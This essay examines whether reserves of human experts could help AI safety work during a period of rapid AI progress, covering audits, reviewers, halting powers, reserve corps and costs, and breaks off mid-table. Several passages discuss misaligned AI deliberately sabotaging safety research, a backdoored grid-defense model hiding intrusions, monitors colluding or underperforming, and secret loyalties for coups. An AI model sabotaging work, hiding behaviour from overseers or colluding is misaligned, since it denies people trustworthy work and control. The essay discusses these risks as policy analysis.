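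Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety plan at a leading AI company that requires this kind of evidence. They cite a randomized experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well, and a 1996 study in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. So audits might improve understanding even of work the auditors never select, because nobody would know in advance what the auditors would ask about.

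Audits would be less useful for checking the judgments that concern Bowkis and colleagues. The proposal requires deep understanding of how a piece of work is designed and built, but only good familiarity with its findings and the analysis behind them. It does not require people to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field generally understands. This is fair, since nobody can fully explain that behavior, but it means that a team could pass with a thorough account of its code and a mistaken belief about what its results imply, especially if the auditors held the same belief.

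Auditing is one of the better jobs for outside experts because it requires independence, which a company's own staff can't easily provide. Auditors also need to check only a sample of the work, so a few could cover a large organization. They would still need to learn the company's systems well enough to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds convincing, which is why Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors embedded in the companies.

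### Whether more reviewers help

Extra reviewers help catch errors that any one of them might miss by chance. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors independently of the others, two reviewers together miss 9% and five miss about 0.2%. But if 10% of errors fall into a blind spot that all the reviewers share, five reviewers would miss slightly more than 10%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

Nobody knows how large the shared part is for AI research. If Bowkis and colleagues are right about training, it will be larger for agents' work than for people's. Adding a hundred people with the same education and assumptions as the company's staff would then improve checking much less than one would expect from their number. Recruiting fewer people who would look for different things would make more sense. A statistician might ask how many runs the agent had discarded, and a security researcher might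 ask what the model could have learned from the file names.

This is in tension with the advice to choose reservists who have worked on the exact problem, since they are likely to share the insiders' assumptions. A reserve could include specialists to judge the details of a result and people from neighboring fields to question its premises. The neighboring experts would need enough preparation to understand the work, and the specialists would need permission to disagree with their hosts.

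Different evidence can also help more than additional reviewers. In the example of the ten reassuring studies, one new study that didn't depend on the shared theory would reduce the risk more than another ten reviews of each paper. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies meant to capture its findings. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test whether anything important was lost. Reviewers could read a few studies properly instead of skimming hundreds.

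Someone would still have to notice that the ten original papers shared an assumption. Ten reviewers who had each read one paper would probably miss it, but one person who had read all ten might see it.

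## Making decisions and taking responsibility for them

A reviewer may notice that ten safety studies share a doubtful assumption, but the company will still release the model unless somebody with the power to stop the release does so. Making a decision goes beyond forming a belief about the work because it commits something, such as money, computing power, a product or a country's word. The person who makes the decision needs the authority to do so and has to answer for the result. An outside expert has no such authority unless an institution has granted it beforehand.

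Crunch time would bring a few very large decisions. A company's leaders would have to decide how much computing power and AI labor to move from making models more capable to making them safe. They or a government might have to halt a model, perhaps one used only inside the company. A foundation might have to put a billion dollars into a single line of research within weeks. Rival governments might have to agree on a slower pace of AI development and on how to enforce it.

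AI agents could draft the options in all these cases, but they could not take responsibility for the choice. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin and colleagues hold that whoever directed a piece of research and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of the work AI did. They consider approval meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand the work. Current measures don't capture this understanding. When Anthropic says that Claude "led" a task, it means that Claude did most of the work from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved it. That definition doesn't require the person to have understood what they approved.

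### Human approval and speed

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024. In a 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she argued that AI progress can become extremely fast only if AI systems do nearly everything, including most of the management, approval and review, because waiting for people limits the pace. She would therefore like companies to report the share of internal pull requests that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A rise in that share would mean that the models had become more capable and that the company was deferring to them more.

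A company could easily track the share of its pull requests that have no human reviewer. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, that share had already reached about a third by the end of the study. But a single code change is a small decision, so a company would learn little from the share about who makes the large ones. Executives could leave all the coding to agents and still choose what to train and when to release it.

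Bodkin and colleagues cite the steps of AI adoption listed by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny puts Anthropic on the third step, where people manage only by exception, and sees it pushing toward the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself. Staff would then set the aims and step in when something looked wrong, so their authority would depend heavily on what they could see.

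Cotra sees a dilemma in having people check AI systems' work. If people check everything, they slow the safety work down along with the rest, and if they don't, they give AI systems the power to take over. She hopes that monitoring and alignment methods will give people good reasons to rely on the systems' output. Until those methods are proven, human approvers from a reserve could help.

Some decisions would probably stay slow even then. Cotra expects AI to help work out what kind of agreement would benefit both the US and China and how to enforce it, but people from both countries would still have to meet, agree on terms they felt good about and ratify them. She also thinks it takes years for the idea of such an agreement to become familiar enough that officials would consider pursuing it. Technical advisers who joined during the negotiations couldn't make up for those years, though advisers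 who had already worked on enforcement with their foreign counterparts might save some time.

### Moving AI labor to safety work

The leading companies say they will use AI to make AI safe. Cotra thinks that if this plan fails, the most likely reason is that they won't move enough AI labor to safety. When she spoke, their plans didn't specify how much they would move. She imagined a company whose AI labor equaled 100,000 very capable people, with perhaps 100 of them working on safety. Moving another 1% of that labor to safety would add the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. A hundred reservists, each as productive as one of those researchers, would add a tenth as much. A reserve would therefore be worth much more if it helped bring about the move than if it did the research itself.

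It is hard to see how outsiders would bring it about, though, while competitors were pressing the company to keep up. Cotra thinks a contract committing companies to spend half their computing power on safety would probably conflict with antitrust law. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and perhaps auditors asking each team what it was working on. She said this would take "extremely technically deep regulators that we just don't really have right now".

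Cotra would prefer companies to raise the share of AI labor devoted to safety gradually as their models improve, because large corporations find sudden changes difficult. If companies did this, nobody would have to make one dramatic decision during crunch time, and a reserve would have less to do.

### Fifty grants in six weeks

Cotra has made decisions in an emergency herself. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people had been counting on grants from its charitable foundation. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding and needed extra staff to handle the applications. Cotra had worked there since 2016, mostly writing long research reports, and had never led a grant. She made about 50 grants in about six weeks.

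If she worked eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had less than five hours for each grant, so she couldn't look into any of them in much depth. She was also dissatisfied that Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research had mostly relied on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about the problem. She wanted to be able to explain how each line of research would reduce the risk.

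The episode is better evidence for surge staffing than for a reserve. Cotra knew the foundation and the research field, and the FTX Foundation had already selected the applicants. Her employer had the money and a procedure for approving grants. An outside expert who arrived during crunch time might have none of these advantages. The episode is also evidence only about speed, since the count of 50 would include grants to the wrong projects as well as good ones.

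Her next large project took the opposite approach. From late 2023 she ran a narrow call for tests of AI agents, with detailed guidance on what would make a test informative, and made $25 million in grants through it. Several colleagues helped part time, but she thinks she might have gone through the grants faster alone, because she struggled to accept work that others had done differently. This problem is common among new managers, and a surge would create many of them.

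Someone senior also has to commit large sums. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually made the case for a grant to a manager, who then made it to someone higher up, and so on through two to four layers. Cotra doubted that anyone would let a junior employee commit a billion dollars, and she didn't know what process should replace this one. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, could imagine a foundation's leader hesitating for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A foundation could reduce the risk of such a delay with little effort by agreeing now on who may approve such a sum and on what evidence.

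By 2026, the field had too few people to give away its money. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funder, and expected a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in the first year and possibly over $100 million. At those rates, 10 to 33 people could direct all of it. Yet Coefficient Giving regularly hired fewer people than planned, and in May it extended a deadline because too few had applied. When it lacked the staff to investigate grants, it usually left the money unspent for another year.

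Some people in the field doubt that grantmaking has to be so short of staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. This is fairly close to a working human reserve for funding decisions. Coefficient Giving replies that much of its new work is finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to found organizations that fill them, which takes much more time and background than responding to applications. It hires some people straight from university but needs experienced managers to supervise them. In crunch time, temporary grantmakers could probably clear a queue of applications, but they would be less useful for deciding what new projects should exist.

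### Inspectors and the power to halt

Governments have fewer technical staff, and new laws could soon require many more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would have to judge what counts as meaningful, which they couldn't do well without understanding how the company does its research.

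The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors intend the emergency power for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). For more than a year, the Secretary might have to judge that danger without any government evaluators inside the company. A reserve of technical experts whom the department could send in the same day would be very valuable during that time, and this is probably the clearest use a government would have for one.

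Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

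More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that proposes terms for evaluators' independence. They want each company to host several evaluation organizations with deep expertise in different risks. They also say no AI company should own or govern these organizations, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. These conditions make sense, but they would rule out some of the people and firms that know the companies' systems best.

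Evaluators may not be trusted even if they are independent of the companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement influential in AI safety. If a reserve recruited all its members from one social circle, a company that disliked a halting order could attack the members instead of discussing the evidence.

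Who should have the power to halt a model is also unsettled. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. It would also make the Commerce Department effectively the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. If only one agency can stop a model, much depends on whether a few officials are competent and can resist pressure.

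### Many people as a check on power

Requiring many people to take part in decisions also makes it harder for one person to seize power. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them, that person could seize power with very little human help, and strikes against the new ruler might achieve nothing. Similarly, a chief executive who had replaced an AI company's staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation without any other person knowing.

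The number of people involved matters here in a way it doesn't for most of the other decisions. Suppose a plan needs the cooperation of several people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing and telling others. The chance that nobody refuses is 59% with five people and about 0.5% with fifty. The people don't need to be brilliant, but the calculation holds only if they understand what the leader is asking of them and the plan depends on their cooperation. It also fails if the leader chose all fifty for their loyalty.

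A human reserve could even weaken this check, because a leader could call in reservists to replace staff who refused to carry out an order. Whoever sets up a reserve should therefore give the power to activate it to someone other than that leader.

Forethought also recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties, and that they share the most capable systems with several independent groups. If AI systems refused reliably, human refusers would be less necessary, but a company's leader might be able to remove that training. Forethought wants technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. Reservists could be useful in a legislature, whose members would otherwise have to rely on the executive or the companies to explain what a model could do.

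### A few officials or a large reserve

These decisions are few, and for most of them, training the people who already hold the authority, along with deputies who could replace them, would probably help more than building a large reserve. Under the SAFE AI Act, one Secretary would issue a halting order. A few executives control a company's computing power, and a few dozen grantmakers could grant a billion dollars. Adding a hundred people to any of these chains of approval would mostly slow it down.

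Cotra doubts, however, that a few officials could raise the alarm alone. If companies reported their internal progress only to a government body of 10 or even 50 people, she thinks, its members would struggle to interpret the evidence quickly and get others to listen. She compares this to the warnings about Covid, which required a society-wide conversation. It would help, for example, if a well-known skeptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and publicly changed position. This is an argument for publishing the data and for having many independent experts who can interpret it, even if they have no formal authority.

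Inspecting companies could also take up most of a hundred-person reserve. If five companies each hosted three evaluation organizations with four people apiece, they would need 60 evaluators. But evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, so it would be better to have them working there before crunch time than waiting on call.

The other danger is that hurried newcomers would approve whatever the AI systems recommended. Cotra had under five hours per grant, and someone deciding whether to release a model might have to review a much longer and more technical file. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff have no real choice but to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the model's output. An official in their first week would be even more tempted to do this.

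The harm from this depends partly on what happens when an official does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, another of the three proposals, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the model would stay unreleased if an overwhelmed official did nothing. If the official can only block releases, the developer can release the model unless the official acts. Newcomers are less dangerous under the approval rule, though their delays would be costly and companies would press them to approve releases. A government could also let new reservists order only a short pause, after which a more experienced official would have to decide.

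Another option is to test people before giving them any authority. Bodkin and colleagues point out that regulators already certify the knowledge of nuclear operators, even though reactor theory is much better understood than the behavior of AI models. Reservists could pass such a test well before they were needed, but they would have to retake it often because the systems they had studied would soon be out of date.

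## Human reserves as insurance against losing AI labor

The jobs considered so far all assume that AI agents do most of the research while people direct it, check it or decide how to act on it. A reserve could also serve as a backup in case a safety team loses the agents when it needs them. Reservists would then not have to outperform AI. A hospital keeps a diesel generator for blackouts even though grid power is cheaper. Whether a hundred people could be a useful backup depends on why the AI labor disappeared, who else lost it, and how much of its work the reservists could take over.

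### Withheld, expensive or untrustworthy models

A leading company might stop selling its best models. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra pointed to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which one company gets so far ahead that it can release products only slightly better than its rivals' and keep its strongest systems for itself. Companies with close competitors have less freedom to hold back their best models, because their investors expect revenue. Cotra thought the leaders would probably still be within about a month of each other when crunch time began, and that anybody with enough money could buy AI labor. She was much less sure about the later stages. If every company grew at the same constant rate, the leader's relative advantage would stay the same, but if growth sped up as AI improved, even a short lead would keep widening.

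Withholding the newest models would mostly hurt outsiders, such as universities, foundations and independent safety groups, who would have older AI instead of none. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and a company held back each model for six months, outsiders' agents could handle tasks of about eight and a half hours while the company's own agents handled tasks of 27 hours. A hundred reservists would add little to the work outsiders' agents could still do. Outsiders would also lose the chance to study the newest model, and reservists could make up for that only if the company let them in to study it.

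Computing power might also become too expensive. A company that rents chips to a safety group gives up the chance to train a stronger model with them, and may charge more as a result. Agents in the weak-to-strong experiment cost $22 per agent-hour, and that price would have to rise about sevenfold to match the cost of human researchers. Reservists would need chips for their own experiments too, so they would avoid the higher price only in work such as theory and planning.

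Cotra suggested that a foundation could protect itself more directly by buying chips, renting them out in normal times and keeping them for its own use in crunch time. It would still need an agreement with a developer to run the latest models on them. A simpler hedge is to hold shares in Nvidia or other companies that gain when computing gets more expensive. Since a foundation can hedge against high prices financially, the risk of high prices is a weak reason to recruit people.

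Money helps much less if the AI systems are untrustworthy. Cotra described a case in which misaligned systems willingly help with capability research but deliberately fail to help with safety. She thinks such systems would have similar reasons to do poor work on biological defense, because good defenses would take away a threat they might later want to use. If developers couldn't get honest work out of them, she said, "we're just on our own". She was fairly optimistic, though, that control techniques, which aim to get useful work from untrusted AI systems, would succeed with early systems.

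A developer that discovered sabotage would also have to recheck the work it had already accepted from the same agents. It couldn't use other copies of the suspect model for this, so it would need trusted people. This review is probably the best use of a reserve when AI labor disappears, but the reservists would have to start quickly. OpenAI's training pause in July lasted two weeks, so reservists who needed two weeks of briefing would have been ready just as it ended.

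### AI that mainly speeds up capability research

Even AI that is available, affordable and honest might be much better at capability research than at safety work. In Cotra's extreme example, it is very good at making future models learn from less data and no good at anything else. Wiblin replied that such a narrow system couldn't cause much trouble by itself. Cotra worried that it might find a method that quickly produced a general and far more powerful system. People would then have known for months that crunch time had begun without having any AI that could help.

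She thinks much safety research is close enough to ordinary machine learning that AI already speeds it up a lot, and expects AI to do worse the further the work gets from machine learning and software. For example, it might write a good plan for producing protective equipment against a pandemic but be unable to run the project. Developers can train a model on people's quick reactions to a plan much more easily than on a year of managing thousands of workers.

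*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, forecasts a milder version of this problem, in which most areas of capability research become ten times faster than today before safety research does. The post scores five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, and a higher score means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The scores combine personal judgments with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with more weight on the personal judgments. The table averages the published scores for each group.

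| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
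| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

A shortage of chips limits safety research less. This is its one large advantage, and it almost cancels the largest disadvantage, that researchers can't easily tell whether they have succeeded, so the smaller factors decide the result. The weight on computing power would have to more than double to make the two averages equal, and leaving out the risk of scheming doesn't reverse the order either. The scores of individual areas overlap, however. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scores only 5.37 because it needs so much computing power, while research on controlling untrusted AI scores 5.78 and testing for dangerous capabilities scores 5.93. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.04.

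The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. The scores rank the areas by how easily AI could speed them up, but they don't translate into dates, so the gap could be short or long. The post's illustration uses a two-year gap, though the author says better AI might speed up all the areas at nearly the same time.

One reader objected that capability research will become harder to automate as models improve. To measure a model that can do most week-long tasks, researchers would have to wait a week or more for results or find a faster substitute for the test, while many safety experiments could keep using tasks that take minutes or hours. The author was willing to defer to the reader about task length, but still thought clear feedback was the main reason to expect capability research to speed up first.

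A complete lack of AI help with safety looks unlikely, since agents in the Anthropic Fellows experiments already do well on safety tasks that a program can score. If the forecast is right, the shortage would be in work like alignment theory. Insuring against it would mean keeping a few people in reserve who can do conceptual research, and perhaps some experienced managers for projects that agents can plan but can't run.

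### Who else would lose AI labor

If AI labor stopped everywhere, for instance because governments restricted all advanced models after a serious incident, capability research would slow down. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, so losing AI's help would cut that pace to about 1.2 times what it was before the doubling. Safety researchers would also work more slowly, but they would have more time, perhaps years instead of months. They would still have to deal with existing models and the risk that one developer would start again before the others.

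Time pressure does not ease in the same way when only some people lose AI labor. A company that stops selling its best models keeps using them itself. If a careful developer restricts its agents after finding sabotage, competitors that have noticed nothing wrong with their own agents may carry on. And if AI is good only at capability research, nobody slows down. In each case, the reserve would have to make up for missing AI labor while other AI labor kept shortening the time left.

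At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a safety team of 100 people that lost its agents would lose 310 agent-workdays each day. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, 100 reservists would replace about a third of that.

The share of lost AI labor that human reservists could replace shrinks as AI labor grows. In Cotra's example, where only about 100 of a company's 100,000 AI workers worked on safety, a hundred reservists could replace all of the safety labor. If the company had moved another 1% of its AI labor to safety, the same reservists could replace about 9%.

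Even these figures may be too generous. People who have spent a year or two directing agents will probably be out of practice at working without them, and so will reservists who have used the same tools in their ordinary jobs. An institution that wanted people to stand in for agents would need to have them practice without agents periodically.

Carlsmith compares automating alignment research with having people do all of it themselves, up to superintelligence. On the automated path, people first aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that if people could succeed alone, they could also succeed with such AI, because it would amount to more human labor. Building it also seems much easier than completing all the research without it. Carlsmith accepts that both paths may fail.

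The comparison depends on the word "safely", so it doesn't apply when developers can't trust their AI. It still implies that people alone are a poor long-term substitute. According to Carlsmith, human labor might be enough if the alignment problem is easy, if AI progress takes a long time, or if the world keeps up a long pause. A reserve could therefore help a safety team get through a gap of several weeks or use a pause well, but it could not replace automated research for a year while competitors kept automating theirs.

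### A federal reserve corps

The most detailed proposal for a reserve is *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a joint report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It recommends that the US government create a National AI Reserve Corps to respond to national security crises involving AI, a different kind of emergency from losing AI labor. The report doesn't address whether reservists would speed up research.

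O'Brien and colleagues give four reasons for calling in outside experts instead of relying on permanent staff. Keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much, and federal pay limits would probably rule it out. People who work with the most advanced systems, outside government, have most of the up-to-date knowledge. A reserve would let the government draw on different skills as threats changed. Finally, with enough preparation, a reserve could bring in experts faster than permanent hiring.

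The reservists would investigate why an AI system had failed, judge what it might do next, contain it and fix it. In one of the report's seven scenarios, power-grid operators use an AI model to defend against cyberattacks. They notice odd fluctuations in the power flow, but the model reports no problems and has stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt it used to catch. A hostile state that has just invaded a US ally may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a signal can switch on. The operators can't turn the model off without losing their main defense in the middle of an attack.

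Reservists would search the logs and the model's past decisions for signs of manipulation and try to work out what triggers the backdoor. They would also write tests for other infrastructure that might have the same problem, and design a way for people to override the model while the operators planned its replacement.

AI agents could now do much of the log analysis, so the task would probably take fewer reservists than it would have in 2025. But an agent from the company that supplied the suspect model might have the same fault. Officials would want advice from someone who had a security clearance, was independent of the supplier, and could explain the risks of leaving the model on and of switching it off. The corps would therefore keep much of its value even if AI did nearly all research.

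Preparing in advance would save the government months. According to the Institute for Law & AI report, even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. If the Commerce Secretary began hiring experts on the day of a first halting order under the SAFE AI Act, most of them would arrive three to six months later.

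Members of the corps would get clearances in advance, keep their ordinary jobs and train together in simulated crises, perhaps twice a year. Former officials told the researchers that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. Members would be special government employees, a status for people who serve up to 130 days a year. A hundred reservists who each served all 130 days would supply about as much labor as 50 full-time staff. According to the report, members would serve for days or weeks at a time, which suits a single incident much better than a crunch time of many months.

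Recruiting for a reserve might be harder than designing it. Only US citizens can get the necessary clearances, and most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Many experts at AI companies own stock that would create conflicts of interest. Their employers may also refuse to lend them during crunch time, which would surely make their skills more valuable to the company. Some researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security, one of the suggested hosts. The department has also had problems with permanent hiring. It hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, and a number of them have since left.

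### ALERT, a reserve of volunteers

Volunteers have already tried to set up a general emergency reserve. *Case for emergency response teams* (2022) proposed ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.) Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech came up with the idea after working on Epidemic Forecasting, a research group that advised legislators and international bodies during the Covid pandemic. A lack of project managers, especially ones who could also do research, was often the group's main bottleneck. The group worked only because its core members already knew each other, and they thought it would have worked much better if they had trained together beforehand.

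The plan was to find 30 to 50 reservists, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organization would hold money and keep its legal paperwork in order, and the team would train for one or two weeks every year. According to a later update, the project had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists.

The project then fell apart. In Manifund's *ALERT*, a request for small donations, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that several people had taken up the idea and then dropped it as their lives changed. Sempere thought the project needed someone to carry it out more than it needed further theory, and restarted it on a smaller scale. According to Sentinel, as the project was later named, the new team never received the original list of candidates. The old organizers instead sent the candidates a new sign-up form, and most of them were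 lost in the move, so within about two years the list had little of its value left.

Sentinel set up one team to forecast disasters and another to respond to them. The forecasters did well. The response team grew to nine people and partly convened around the Iranian strikes on Israel, which the forecasters had anticipated a week ahead, but it took no action. Sempere was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks in advance than of doing anything about it. In a later appeal for funds, Sentinel called its reserve team "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable" and said it had cut back emergency response for lack of money. It hoped to build an alert system that would ask volunteers about their skills when they signed up.

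ALERT tried to prepare for every kind of catastrophe with part-time volunteers and very little money, so its failure is weak evidence about a funded corps for AI. Any reserve would still have to keep its list of members current and decide what they should do in an emergency. The volunteers who checked the Riemann hypothesis proof in a day had an agreed set of questions and already knew the tools. A reserve meant to replace missing AI labor would need equally clear tasks, such as rechecking the work of agents that a developer no longer trusted.

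## Whether reserves deserve scarce preparation effort

Even with clear tasks, reservists would cost money, and organizing them would take up the time of capable managers, who are scarce in AI safety. That money and time could instead go to permanent jobs or to software that lets existing staff supervise more agents.

### Paying for AI labor instead of people

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid the salaries of people doing research, policy analysis and advocacy. She thought AI systems might be better than most of these people at their work within a few years, and that most of the money should then go to renting chips or buying access to models. She wanted the foundation to prepare by repeatedly testing whether AI could do its grantees' work and by separately tracking its spending on AI for them. A roster of reserve researchers would instead commit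 money to human labor for roughly the time when Cotra thinks AI labor might become the better purchase.

Her advice on what to prepare follows from the same forecast, that AI systems in crunch time will think faster than people and understand the situation better than anyone does today. She recommends that people now do the things that take a long time no matter who does them, and the things AI will be worst at. Her examples, neither of which requires a list of researchers on call, are physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines, and public familiarity with ideas such as a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down.

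Some theoretical research also belongs in the first group. Cotra pointed out that a deep problem may need three or four insights in a row, and a hundred AI systems working in parallel can't start on the second until one of them has found the first. A theorist on a salary now, rather than on a retainer until crunch time, might find the first insight before crunch time begins.

A reserve might also be recruited for skills that AI is about to acquire. Cotra expects crunch-time AI to be very good at AI research by definition, so developers could use it to improve models at whatever they still do badly, such as biological defense or moral philosophy.

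In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues for building tools immediately. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years might largely decide whether AI turns out very well or very badly, and wants each new model to start improving safety on the day it appears. In one example, a team wants to use new models to monitor other AI systems. Before the next model arrives, the team prepares tests of whether it would collude with the systems it watches and whether it is underperforming on purpose, and builds an automated process for attacking and improving monitors. When the model comes out, the team runs the tests and, if the model passes, adds it to the process.

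This is what Hobbhahn calls pipeline automation, in which AI follows procedures that people have already worked out. Hobbhahn was much more skeptical in 2025 that AI could take over research itself, including the ideas, but thought people could prepare for that too. They could write up well-defined projects for agents to do later, and develop measures that distinguish real progress from gaming across thousands of proposals. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers in some fields should spend a good part of their time writing proposals instead of carrying them out.

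Together, these arguments make a serious case against a reserve. The people who could organize one could instead build benchmarks or monitoring tools that their colleagues would use every week, while a roster would go unused until an emergency.

### How long the tools would last

Tools, like reserves, can become outdated. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. The aim is a head start of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer. A developer that builds review software for one generation of agents may have to rebuild it for the next, just as a reserve would have to retrain its members.

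Tools can also arrive too late. One reader of the post thought that setting up the infrastructure for automated safety research could take more than two years, even with the models already available. Another worried that if developers automated the experimental part of alignment without its theoretical foundations, they would probably start recursive self-improvement with no framework likely to hold for a superintelligence. Better tools for experiments would make that mistake easier, but a few people who can judge theory might help prevent it.

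Money saved for AI labor could also lose much of its value before anybody spends it. In a newsletter, Jack Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that if one high-end chip could run an AI software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, or 15 times the market price when he wrote. At $22 an agent-hour, the price in the weak-to-strong experiment, $6 million would keep 31 agents running around the clock for a year. If that whole price rose fifteenfold, the money would keep only two running. Patel's estimate assumes that chip owners could charge as much as an engineer earns, and competition between them might keep the price well below that. But if he is right, AI labor would cost about as much as human labor just when a foundation wanted to buy a lot of it. This is a reason to spend on tools early, and it weakens the argument that human labor will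 be the expensive option.

### What takes long to build

Cotra's advice to start early on whatever takes long also supports some kinds of reserve, such as a roster of people with security clearances. But a government could cut much of the wait for clearances by changing its procedures, without keeping anybody on a roster. According to *US Tech Force* by LawAI, which helped write the reserve corps proposal, agencies can issue interim clearances, which save months, and clearances have sometimes taken only days when an agency's head or the White House treated a case as urgent.

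Working relationships are harder to speed up. Hobbhahn expects powerful AI to do little to accelerate changes to an organization's norms, which usually take months or years. Researchers also need credibility with the people who control the agents. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI labor will make a long-term research idea useful only if a company's leaders, or agents they defer to, choose to pursue it. It therefore advises researchers to build their credibility now and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would help. The same applies to reservists. An outsider who told a company in crunch time that its safety tests all rested on one bad assumption would be taken more seriously if the staff already knew that person's work.

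Experience takes the longest to build, and a reserve does not make senior researchers less scarce. It can, however, help them contribute sooner by getting them cleared, showing them the systems and letting the staff learn whose judgment to trust.

This preparation takes staff time, which limits how large a reserve should be. If each reservist needs five days of a staff member's time a year, a hundred reservists take 500 days, or the full working year of more than two people on a 50-person team. Twenty reservists would take 100 days. So Cotra's advice favors a small reserve of people who work with the staff regularly over a long list of people who have agreed to come when needed.

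Some of the preparation that makes agents useful would also help reservists. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a forum post from January 2025, says that AI's abilities are growing faster than organizations learn to use them, which it calls an "institutional overhang". It recommends that safety organizations make one person responsible for automation and write thorough, current documentation of their projects, so that AI systems have the context they need. Reservists could read the same documentation, so a company that wrote it for its agents might cut a reservist's briefing from weeks to days without extra work.

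### A $6 million comparison

The bottleneck formula gives a rough way to compare a reserve with tools. With 50 experienced people and a span of oversight (s) of 20, output is 1,000 as long as people are the limit.

Suppose an institution pays a hundred people $20,000 a year each to stay trained and available. Over three years this costs $6 million, not counting pay for work during the emergency. When they are called up, half of them come, and each is half as effective as an insider. That adds 25 effective people, and output rises 50%, from 1,000 to 1,500. To match this, tools that cost the same would have to raise s from 20 to 30.

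The 50% turnout is a guess, though federal hiring has seen similar losses. According to LawAI, in the ten years before the Presidential Management Fellows program ended in 2025, half the finalists in this program for recruiting early-career staff never got a federal position. Two likely reasons were that agencies had to pay $8,000 for each finalist they hired and that finalists tired of waiting and took other jobs. Reservists would drop out for different reasons, such as employers refusing to release them. The table shows how much the comparison depends on turnout and effectiveness.

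| What the roster provides | Net effective people added | Gain in output | Span that tools must reach to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
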